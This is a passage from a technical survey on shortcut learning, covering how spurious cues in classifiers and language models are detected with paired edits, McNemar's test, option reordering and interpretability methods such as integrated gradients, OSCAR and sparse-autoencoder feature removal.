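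The same edits work on reward models, for instance by making a response longer without adding content.

### HANS and contrast sets

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, the best-known early test that sets a cue against the core feature. It checks natural language inference models for the word-overlap shortcut described in the previous section. In every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. A model that relies on overlap labels every pair an entailment and gets half of them right. BERT and other models that did well on ordinary test pairs mislabeled most of the pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow.

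Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020 to test whether a model responds to the fact that decides the answer. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test items, usually so that the right answer changes. Under the stricter of the usual scores, a model passes a set only if it answers every version correctly, so it gains little from always giving the same answer or from a lucky guess.

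Later tests extended both ideas to language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. ShortcutQA edits reading questions to add or remove cues such as overlapping words, and Shortcut Suite tests inference for shortcuts based on vocabulary, overlap, position and style. The paper also lists the share of predictions that change after an edit, a simple measure that needs no labels.

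### Building a pair and checking it

The safest way to change a deciding fact is to replace a value, such as a date or service tier, with another of the same kind. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses such replacements to imitate users who correct themselves. A language model checks the edits and accepts only those that replace a single value and leave the surrounding text alone. It rejects edits that add or remove information, such as changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends", and replacements that differ too much in length from the original.

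The edited version also needs a correct label. If a written rule determines the answer, a program can reapply it. Otherwise, someone who has not seen the original should label the edited version, because a person who knows about the edit may expect it to change the answer.

Even a careful edit can change more than the tester intended. Pasting a different scanner mark onto an X-ray may leave a seam that the model responds to. To check for this, the tester can cut out the original mark and paste it back. A similar control works for text. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the names of their options or the options' definitions. They swapped the definitions of options named "yes" and "no", then did the same with options named "0" and "1". If rearranging the definitions had an effect of its own, it would appear in both cases.

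Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found a flaw of this sort in their own first design. They wrote tickets with two possible decisions, A and B, one defined by a rule for escalating the ticket and the other as "none of the above applies". One model favoured whichever option had the more specific definition, so its accuracy changed by 6.6 points when they swapped the letters. This looked like a preference for a letter or position, but the difference shrank to 0.2 points when they replaced the catch-all definition with an explicit negation of the rule.

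When reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, the tester has to compare the text of the option the model chose, whatever its letter or position. If the letters stay in place and only the texts move, each text that moves changes both letter and position, so the tester cannot tell which change affected the answer.

Finally, the tester should send some unedited requests twice, because hosted models can vary from call to call. When Sun and colleagues did this with 300 questions, at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed, so an edit that changes 2% of decisions is barely distinguishable from no edit.

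### Counting the changes

Suppose a tester rewords the question in each of 500 items without changing the correct answers. The model got 400 items right before the edit. After the edit, it gets 45 of those wrong and 15 of the other 100 right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 355 | 45 | 400 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| **Total** | 370 | 130 | 500 |

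Accuracy falls by 6 points (30 of 500 items), but correctness changes on 60 items, or 12%. The share of answers that changed may be higher, since the model may have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 85 items it got wrong both times.

McNemar's test checks whether the drop could be chance. It uses only the items whose correctness changed. If the edit were as likely to help as to harm, about half of the 60 changes would go each way. The statistic is

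(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

without the continuity correction, which would lower it to 14.0. Chance produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases and above 15 in about one case in 10,000. When fewer than about 25 items change, it is better to calculate the exact probability of the split, as for a series of coin tosses.

Testing both wordings on the same items makes the comparison more precise. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy is 6 ± 3 points, but it would be 6 ± 5.2 points if the tester had used different items for each wording and got the same accuracies.

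However, McNemar's test detects only a change in accuracy. If 30 answers had become wrong and 30 had become right, the statistic would be zero even though correctness changed on 12% of the items. To show this kind of instability, the tester has to compare the 12% with how often correctness changes when the same request is repeated.

The test also assumes that the items are independent. If all 45 losses came from three templates with different names filled in, they would amount to three observations rather than 45. To account for this, a tester can resample whole templates, drawing them at random with replacement many times and recalculating the drop each time. A tester who compares many edits or models also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Holm's correction sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops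 at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### TypedBench: answers that follow from a written rule

TypedBench, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, uses many such edits to test models that give fast judgements. Its seven generators, which are programs that write new test cases, cover support tickets, phishing emails, passages that may answer a query, server logs, requests that may break a company policy, messages that may be attacks on an AI assistant, and tickets in German, Spanish, French and Hindi.

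Each generator starts with a template, fills in details such as names and amounts at random, and computes the right answers from stated rules. The rule for ticket priority gives 0 to 2 points for the problem's urgency, 1 for an angry customer and 1 for the gold or enterprise tier, for a maximum of 4. For example, an angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address and can still log in gets 1 point for urgency, 1 for anger and 1 for tier, a total of 3. The edits draw on a separate stream of random numbers, so the details of the original ticket stay the same.

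Sharma and colleagues tested six checkpoints, or trained versions of models: Jev 1.13.0, two versions of the open model Laya (421 million parameters), and the open model Kev at 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Laya is an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, while Kev is a decoder, which works from left to right like most language models. The main tests used 500 tickets and 500 emails.

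**Rewording.** The researchers wrote a full statement of the priority rule and five paraphrases before testing. Across these wordings, Jev's accuracy varied from 70.8% to 94.6%, the 24-point range mentioned earlier, with a median of 87.4%. The Kev models varied by 12 to 18 points around medians of 28% to 57%. Jev had the widest accuracy range of the six checkpoints but changed its answers least often between wordings, 21% of the time compared with 29% to 40% for the others. This is possible because a model that is usually wrong can switch between wrong answers with little effect on its accuracy. Jev is usually right, so when it changes an answer, it usually gains or loses a correct one.

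Changes to the ticket itself lowered Jev's scores less. Jev lost 6 points on priority when the whole text was in capitals, its largest loss from any change in spelling, case or spacing, and it lost at most half a point when irrelevant lines were added. One version of Laya lost 30.5 points in choosing a department when the text was in capitals.

**Removing the deciding fact.** When the customer's tier was missing, two priority levels fitted equally well. The Kev models put only 0.28 to 0.51 of their probability on their top level, while Jev put 0.89 on its top level. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence is not driven by the evidence and that the Kev models split their probability between the two levels. The first conclusion has better support than the second. Even with the tier present, the Kev models were right about priority only about 28% to 57% of the time and were underconfident,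 so their confidence was already low before the edit. To show that they responded to the missing line, one would need to know how much each model's confidence changed.

Another edit removed the correct department from the list of options. When the list included "none of the above", Jev chose it in only 56% of 54 cases, compared with 93% to 98% for the Kev models. Without that option, Jev's average confidence was 0.89, not far below its 0.99 on ordinary tickets.

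Sharma and colleagues also calculated what happens when software uses Jev's probabilities to make decisions. In their example, the penalty is 2 per level for setting a ticket's priority too low and 1 per level for setting it too high. Acting on Jev's top answer led to a total penalty of 1,080 per 10,000 decisions. Choosing the level with the lowest expected penalty, calculated from Jev's probabilities, led to a total of 2,300.

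Underconfidence can cause this. Suppose Jev gives level 2 a probability of 0.64 and level 3 a probability of 0.36. The expected loss is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 for choosing level 2 and 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 for choosing level 3, so the software raises the ticket to level 3. But when Jev gives an answer a probability of 0.64, it is right more than 64% of the time, and most of the tickets the software moved already had the right priority. Temperature scaling with the fitted value of 0.66 would change the probabilities to about 0.71 and 0.29, and the ticket would stay at level 2.

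Phishing was a more extreme case. If a missed attack costs as much as 20 false alarms, the software should flag any email that has more than a 1/21 (4.8%) probability of being an attack. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the software flagged 498 of 500. Using the probabilities often helped models whose top answers were poor. It reduced the cost of the 4-billion-parameter Kev's priority decisions from 8,980 to 5,000, but raised the 9-billion-parameter version's cost from 4,780 to 7,960.

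**Templated text.** Sharma and colleagues caution that the generated cases are less natural than real messages. The 500 tickets come from only 15 templates, and the phishing generator can write only about 590 distinct texts, ignoring numbers. This repetition can affect whether a result is statistically significant. In a further test with 3,000 new phishing emails, acting on Jev's probabilities led to a significantly higher loss than acting on its top answer when the researchers resampled emails. The difference was not significant when they resampled templates, because it came from a single template. The higher loss on ticket priority remained significant when they resampled templates.

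### Reordering the options

Changing the order of the options should not change the model's choice, unless an option refers to the others by position. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,700 difficult exam questions to two versions of Jev, twelve open models with similar interfaces and six language models. Each model received every question with the options in their original order, in reverse order and in six random orders, with each option keeping its letter.

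Jev was right about half the time in every order of the answer options, and each version's accuracy varied by only about 1.5 percentage points. But the number of questions it had failed at least once grew by 27.3% for Jev 1.13, from 845 in the original order to 1,076 after all eight orders, and by 28.5% for Jev 1.14, from 840 to 1,079. When the researchers reversed the options, Jev 1.14 got 113 questions wrong that it had previously got right and 120 right that it had previously got wrong. It also switched from one wrong answer to another on 176 more, so 24% of its choices changed. McNemar's statistic for this reversal is only 0.2 because the losses and gains nearly cancel.

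The set of questions a model has failed at least once can only grow as trials are added, so its growth alone doesn't show that order matters. Song and colleagues therefore also sent each question eight times in its original order. Jev lost about 9% of its initially correct answers at some point in these repeats, compared with 27% to 28% when the order changed, so about a third of the loss would have occurred without reordering. In the twelve open models, repetition caused almost no losses (0% to 1.3%), but reordering caused losses of 23% to 64%.

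Comparing Jev with the language models is harder because the models initially get different questions right. On the 487 questions that Jev and the six language models all got right at first, Jev stayed correct in all eight orders on about 85%. GPT-6.1-sol did so on 98.4% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 69.6%. The language models ran with a low level of reasoning rather than none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Jev's design.

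Some of these losses probably come from guessing. If a model can't tell which answer is right, the order of the options may decide its choice, and a lucky guess in one order becomes a wrong one in the next. Jev lost 54% to 55% of its initial successes on hard questions but still lost 16% to 20% on easy ones with ten options, so guessing on hard questions isn't the whole explanation. On MMLU-Pro, an exam on which Jev was right about 86% of the time, the two versions lost 8.7% and 10.2% of their initial successes when the options were reordered, compared with 1.1% and 2.7% when the questions were repeated.

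Asking Jev the same question with the options in several orders and taking a vote raised its accuracy by only about one point. Even when Jev chose the same option in all eight orders, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Consistency under reordering is necessary for trusting an answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

A developer can instead build a model whose answers hardly depend on the order of the options. Most decoders process the options from left to right, so what they compute for the third option can depend on the first two. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) prevents this by having the model process each option using the question but none of the other options. Position numbers also start from the same value in each option, so the model has no information about which came first. The model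 compares the options only at the end, when it converts their scores into probabilities.

Across three small models, this cut the share of choices that changed with the order from 7–18% to 0.1–1.2%. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points. In one model, separating the options without resetting the positions left 3.8% of choices changing, while resetting the positions alone made the order effect worse than in the original design. Amit trained each version only once, so the differences in accuracy are less certain than the reduction in order effects. A model built this way can't compare two options directly while reading them, which some questions require. Reducing sensitivity to order didn't help the model handle data from other sources, where accuracy was about the same with either design.

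### When an option's name contradicts its definition

A request to a model like Jev gives each option a short name and a definition. The developer writes the rule in the definition and uses the name to read the model's answer. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model follows the names or the definitions, using 1,200 yes/no questions on tasks such as checking invoices and sorting security alerts. They swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and counted how often the model chose a different definition than before. The rate would be 0% for a model that follows only the definitions and 100% for one that follows only the names.

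When the names "yes" and "no" were swapped between the two definitions, Jev changed its choice of definition on 32.5% of the questions, compared with 2.1% for the names "0" and "1" and about 2.0% for random strings such as "xg6a6". The yes/no swap lowered Jev's balanced accuracy from 71.3% to 51.6%, close to chance. Laya changed its choice on 76.9% of the questions with "yes" and "no", and on 6.5% with "0" and "1". The yes/no swap also mostly reversed Laya's ranking of cases. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one fell from 93.8% to 23.2%.

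Azizi and colleagues traced the cause in open models with the same kind of interface, but did not test Jev. They compared a version of Laya with a separate model called VON on two datasets. The first contains 833 ordinary classification items (film reviews and inference), where the names already describe the classes. The second contains 3,500 generated tickets, where only the definitions state the rule.

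| What the request contains | Laya, ordinary items | VON, ordinary items | Laya, ticket rules | VON, ticket rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% | 74.2% | 85.2% |
| Letters and definitions | 79.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Usual names, no definitions | 85.6% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 50.0% |
| Exchanged names and definitions | 13.6% | 85.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |

On the ordinary items, Laya did as well without definitions as with them, although the second row shows that it could use them when it had to. On the tickets, renaming "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised its accuracy by 15 points. Swapping the two names had a less consistent effect. This version of Laya did better with the swapped names than with the usual ones, but another version's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 53.0%.

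VON gave the same results whatever the names were because its code puts only the definition into the model's input, while Laya's code puts in "name: definition". Azizi and colleagues edited this one expression in each program, without retraining either model, to remove the names from Laya's input and add them to VON's. The names then had no effect on Laya's answers, and its accuracy on the tickets was 89.1%. VON's accuracy on the ordinary items with exchanged names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. This is unusually strong evidence that including the names in the input causes the effect, because the researchers could both remove the effect and create it.

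The effect doesn't require the special output layer of these models. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that scores the option texts, gained 12 points on the tickets when letters replaced the names.

Exchanging the names made Laya's confidence misleading. On ordinary items with the usual names, Laya was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 81% of the time. With exchanged names, this fell to 24%, so its more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. A rule that accepts confident answers and sends doubtful ones to a person would then tend to accept the wrong ones.

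A developer can check for the problem by sending two requests that differ only in the option names. If the probabilities differ by more than they do between identical requests, the names are affecting the answer. Whether to remove them depends on the task, because a name is a useful feature when its usual meaning matches the developer's rule and a spurious one when it doesn't. Removing the names lowered Laya's accuracy on the ordinary items from 84.9% to 80.7%, because the names are informative there.

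### A shortcut or an ambiguous question?

A model may change its answer when a question is reworded because it relies on a cue in the wording, or because the new wording asks something different. Sharma and colleagues found an example that could be either. Jev was right 99% of the time when they asked whether an email was a phishing attack, and equally accurate when they asked whether it was legitimate and "NOT" an attack, so it can handle negation. Its accuracy fell to 76% when they asked, "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" A cautious reader might answer "no" about a legitimate email that looks slightly odd, so some of these errors may be reasonable answers to a different question.

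Laya's trouble with negation is easier to diagnose. One version recognised angry customers with 84% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 19% when the question asked whether the customer was calm, "i.e. NOT expressing anger". The model answered largely as if the question had not been reversed, and no sensible reading of the question makes those answers right.

To check for ambiguity, a tester can have independent readers answer the question in each wording. If careful readers also disagree, the tester should fix the question before blaming the model. Sharma and colleagues gave samples of their cases to Claude Fable 5.1, which matched all 300 labels on the ticket questions. Its answers differed from ten of 330 labels in the set about attacks on an assistant, and all ten came from three templates in which the rule did not settle the answer. The full agreement on the ticket questions is good evidence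 that they have clear answers, though ideally the check would cover every paraphrase.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that DistilBERT, a small classifier, got every ticket and phishing question right after training on similar cases, and conclude that the questions aren't ambiguous. That inference is weaker, because DistilBERT saw only the tickets and emails, not the wording of the questions. Its success shows that the tickets and emails contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the questions express the rules clearly.

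Edits that create a contradiction are especially easy to criticize as ambiguous. If a developer names an option "no" and defines it as "A human should inspect this run", a person might also wonder which part is wrong. Azizi and colleagues accept this objection and base their argument on requests without contradictions. "Escalate" and "A" are both compatible with the same definition, so the 15-point difference between them can't come from conflicting instructions. Azizi and colleagues also told Laya that the names were arbitrary and that it should go by the definitions. If the problem had been doubt about whether to follow the name or the definition, this instruction should have removed most of it, but it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

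Shortening a question can also change the answer by removing information the model needs. One of the deliberately difficult versions of the priority question in TypedBench omits the definitions of urgency levels 0 and 1. A model may do worse on this version simply because it lacks those definitions. To check, the tester can restore the definitions and run the test again. If the errors disappear, the question was incomplete. If they remain, the tester can look for a cue that predicts them.

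## Looking inside the model for the features it uses

A paired edit works only if the tester can change the cue in the input. A tester can paste a scanner mark onto an X-ray but can't edit the patient's sex, which models can often predict from the image. A tester with access to the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and answer) can look for the cue in them and remove it. Outside testers can't do this with Jev, because its interface returns only probabilities.

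### The four steps of an internal audit

1. Form a hypothesis about the cue, for example from a group of errors or a partial-input test.
2. Locate the part of the network that carries the cue.
3. Remove or alter that part.
4. Measure accuracy again on cases where the cue and the core feature point to different answers.

The two-hospital example shows the steps in their simplest form. Take the model that uses both the shadow on the lung (s) and the scanner mark (m), and let each be +1 if it points to disease and −1 if it points to health. The model computes

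log-odds of disease = 1.39 s + 2.94 m

where 1.39 is the logarithm of 4 and 2.94 the logarithm of 19. Suppose the tester suspects the mark, finds the term 2.94 m and sets it to zero. Among patients whose mark points to the wrong diagnosis, accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, which confirms that the model relied on the mark. Accuracy over all patients at the training hospital falls from 95% to 80%, so a tester who measured only that would think the edit had damaged the model. In fact, the edit has turned it into the shadow-only model, which is calibrated at both hospitals.

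A real network's activations mix many properties of the input and have no separate term for the mark, so the tester may remove only part of the cue, or some of the core feature with it. The tester should also remove a random part of the activations of the same size and check that removing it does not have the same effect.

### Why finding a feature is not enough

The second step is not enough, because a network can represent a cue without using it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained networks to recognise blond hair on a biased set of photographs, with 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They also trained networks on a roughly balanced set. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, to tell men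 from women using each network's last hidden layer.

With one type of network, ResNet50, the probe ranked a random man and a random woman correctly 98.2% of the time for the biased version and 97.2% for the balanced one. For detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the figures were 92.4% and 90.9%. The balanced networks contained almost as much information about sex as the biased ones but relied on it far less, and their worst-group accuracy was much higher. The probe's results differed more for another type of network on the X-rays (87.7% and 75.8%), but the balanced version still contained information about sex.

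The third step can mislead as well. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that encoded sex, the biased networks classified as before. Their worst-group accuracy was low, so they probably did rely on sex, perhaps through other directions that carried the same information. An edit that has no effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the cue. The tester should at least train a new probe after the edit and check that it can no longer find the cue.

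### Attribution maps and integrated gradients

An attribution map divides the credit for an answer among the pixels or words of the input. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly. This method fails when a model is nearly certain. In the example, when the shadow and the mark both point to disease, the probability is 0.987 and its gradient with respect to the mark is only 0.04. The mark therefore seems unimportant, although reversing it would lower the probability to 0.174.

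Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path leads from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

attribution of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the outputs at the real input and the baseline. With a baseline of s = m = 0, the probability in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.987. Integrated gradients attributes 0.33 of this increase to the mark and 0.16 to the shadow. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points.

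The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get an attribution of zero and a cue made of them would not appear on the map. A map also shows only where the evidence is, so if it highlights a bird's bill, the model may be using the bill's shape or its colour.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps to find shortcuts that nobody had suspected. They computed a map for every image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and clustered them, so that each cluster represented one way of reaching the answer. For an older type of image classifier, one cluster of horse maps highlighted a corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they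 pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

The hypothesis that the classifier relied on the tag came from the clustering, and the edits showed that it was correct. The same clustering method, SpRAy, produced groups that were useless for choosing a model on the Follicles dataset, so its success with the horses doesn't guarantee that it will work on other data.

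### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

The most important negative result comes from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They built models with a known shortcut, such as a hospital tag added to all hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had put in another class and counted how often the answer changed to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of the answers changed this way and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

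The researchers then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical images. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps from spurious models scored between 0.65 and 0.67 for three of the four attribution methods and 0.81 for the fourth. So the maps highlight a visible tag if the tester gives the model a tagged image. But maps from normal models, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a normal model was using it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

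To imitate a tester who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the cue. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the maps would not alert the tester. The three lower figures are hard to interpret because they count as weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Judging them would require knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are.

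The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw attribution maps, some saw the training images that most influenced an answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. A control group saw only the model's answers.

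| What participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, after a warning about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious than answers alone did, but no group rejected the spurious model without a warning. Even after a warning, only the TCAV group did. The cues were artificial and the participants weren't specialists in dogs or medicine, so a radiologist might do better with X-rays.

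Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain the information but people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on 60 models it had not seen. When the cue was a stripe, the classifier was right 83% of the time using attribution maps and 88% using influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the cue was noise spread over the whole image, it was right 72% and 80% of the time.

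The reply doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the classifier learned from 140 models, some of which the researchers had made to rely on that same cue. It was trained on examples of how reliance on a stripe appears in a map, and a tester who has never thought of stripes wouldn't have such examples. Cardozo and colleagues do show that comparing maps statistically can reveal more than inspecting them.

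### OSCAR: comparing maps across three models

OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues propose, makes such a statistical comparison for a cue that the tester suspects and has labels for. It is useful for properties such as sex that people can't easily see in an X-ray or brain scan. It needs three models:

- the test model, which may rely on the cue
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data where the cue and the answer are nearly unrelated
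- a cue model, trained to predict the cue itself

For each model, the tester computes an attribution map of every test image, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. The model's profile is the median rank of each region across all images. If the test model relies on sex, its profile should resemble the cue model's.

Some resemblance is to be expected even without a shortcut, because all three models may concentrate on the middle of the face. OSCAR therefore uses the partial correlation, which removes what the test model (T) and the cue model (C) each share with the balanced model (B):

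r(T, C given B) = (r_TC − r_TB × r_CB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_CB²))

For example, if T and C correlate at 0.64 and each correlates with B at 0.8, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. There is then no sign of a shortcut, even if the maps look very similar.

The partial correlations for the heavily biased models were 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, the partial correlation fell below zero for hair colour and towards zero for the X-rays, and worst-group accuracy rose. The simple correlation between the test model and the cue model was less sensitive to the change, so training the balanced model is worth the effort.

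The p-values are less trustworthy than the correlations. They come from shuffling the regions at random, which treats each region as an independent observation. But Grad-CAM makes the maps from the activations of a late layer, which for ResNet50 with images of this size is a grid of only 7 × 7 cells. The program enlarges this grid to cover the picture, so the 256 regions aren't independent measurements and the p-values will be too small.

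Achara and colleagues also carried out the last two steps of the audit. They weakened the activations in regions linked to gender or sex and strengthened those linked to the task. They measured accuracy on images they had not used to choose how large to make these changes.

| Network and task | Worst group before | Worst group after | With randomly shifted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, hair colour | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
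| InceptionV3, hair colour | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the regions mattered. The second row is weaker evidence, because results with shifted regions had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and 38.0% is only one standard deviation above their mean. The method hardly helped on the X-rays. Signs of sex may be spread across the image, and fluid doesn't collect in one fixed place, so no fixed set of regions separates signs of sex from signs of fluid. Because it uses fixed regions, OSCAR requires images that line up with one another, such as cropped faces or scans fitted to a standard brain.

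### Scoring single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, look for the cue in single neurons of the last hidden layer. Their neuron spurious score requires an outline of the cue in each image. For every neuron, they compute a Grad-CAM map and keep only its strongest part. The score is the share of this part that lies inside the outline, averaged over N images:

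s_i = (1/N) Σ_j (highlighted pixels of neuron i inside the cue in image j / all highlighted pixels of neuron i in image j)

A neuron that responds only to the cue scores 1, and one that never responds to it scores 0.

The researchers tested this on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, a coloured patch appears in 47% of the images of harmless lesions and in none of the malignant ones. ResNet18, a convolutional network (which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels), identified only 37% of malignant lesions when they added a patch. The scores of its neurons ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded consistently to the patch and others to the lesion, while those with intermediate scores switched between the two depending on the image.

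The patch neurons were easy to find, but removing those that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy from 37% to only 40%. Removing a larger patch-related component spread over the whole network made accuracy nearly the same with and without a patch, but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%. That component evidently also carried information about the disease.

Vision transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other from the first layer, had no such clear patch neurons. On skin lesions, the transformer ViT-B/16 had an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet18. In one layer, some of the units that relate parts of the image connected the lesion with the patch. Le and colleagues suggest that transformers mix the cue and the core feature more thoroughly, and that their neurons score low because the neurons' maps are spread out.

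The second explanation doesn't fit the bird photographs, where ViT-B/16 averaged only 0.14. The cue there is the background, so a map spread evenly over the photograph would score the background's share of the picture, which is usually far more than 14%. The average may be low partly because a neuron with no highlighted region counts as zero. Scores are therefore hard to compare across different kinds of network or cues of different sizes.

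### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a score for each answer as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only this layer, on data in which the cue no longer predicted the answer. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks. They concluded that a network that relies on a background often learns the core features too, but gives them too little weight.

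Le and colleagues repeated the procedure and measured the neuron scores before and after.

| Network and data | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average neuron score before | Average neuron score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet18, birds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, birds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

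Accuracy in the worst group rose by 20 to 60 points, although the neurons still in use responded to the cue about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer doesn't eliminate the spurious correlations the network has learned. This is true of the network's activations but not necessarily of its answers. Suppose one neuron responds to both the lesion and the patch, and another responds to the patch alone. If the last layer subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's, the answer depends only on the lesion. Removing the second neuron would then make the answer depend on the patch again.

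The neuron score therefore doesn't measure whether an answer relies on the cue, because it leaves out the last layer's weights. Judged by worst-group accuracy, which does measure this, the retrained models relied on the patch much less. PruSC, a different method that switches off weights throughout the network, reached a similar accuracy on skin lesions with ResNet18 (73%) while cutting the average neuron score to 0.18. So a fall in the score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better model.

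The success of retraining shows that the last hidden layer contains core features that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show that the network learned them from the biased data. The networks in the table were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and may have learned the shapes of birds there.

Another experiment by Le and colleagues does show that a model trained on biased data still makes some use of core features. They trained ResNet18 on bird images in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. On balanced test data, it correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. Judging by ResNet18's errors on the other two groups, a classifier that used only the background would have got about 6% and 1% right.

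Retraining the last layer requires examples in which the cue and the answer are unrelated, so someone must already know the cue. It can't supply core features that the network never learned, and high accuracy on familiar data may hide that they are missing. Retraining may also lower average accuracy. ResNet18's average accuracy fell from 85% to 79% on skin lesions, although it rose from 83% to 87% on birds.

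### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of directions that are easier to interpret. It expresses an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and f_i(x) is its strength for the input x. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

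In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so nothing in the data indicated that the classifier should predict profession rather than gender.

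To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they applied integrated gradients inside the network, averaging the gradient over ten points on a path from the feature's actual value to zero. This produced 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, and set those to zero. Many of them had to do with gender, such as one that promoted words associated with women.

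| Classifier | Correct profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
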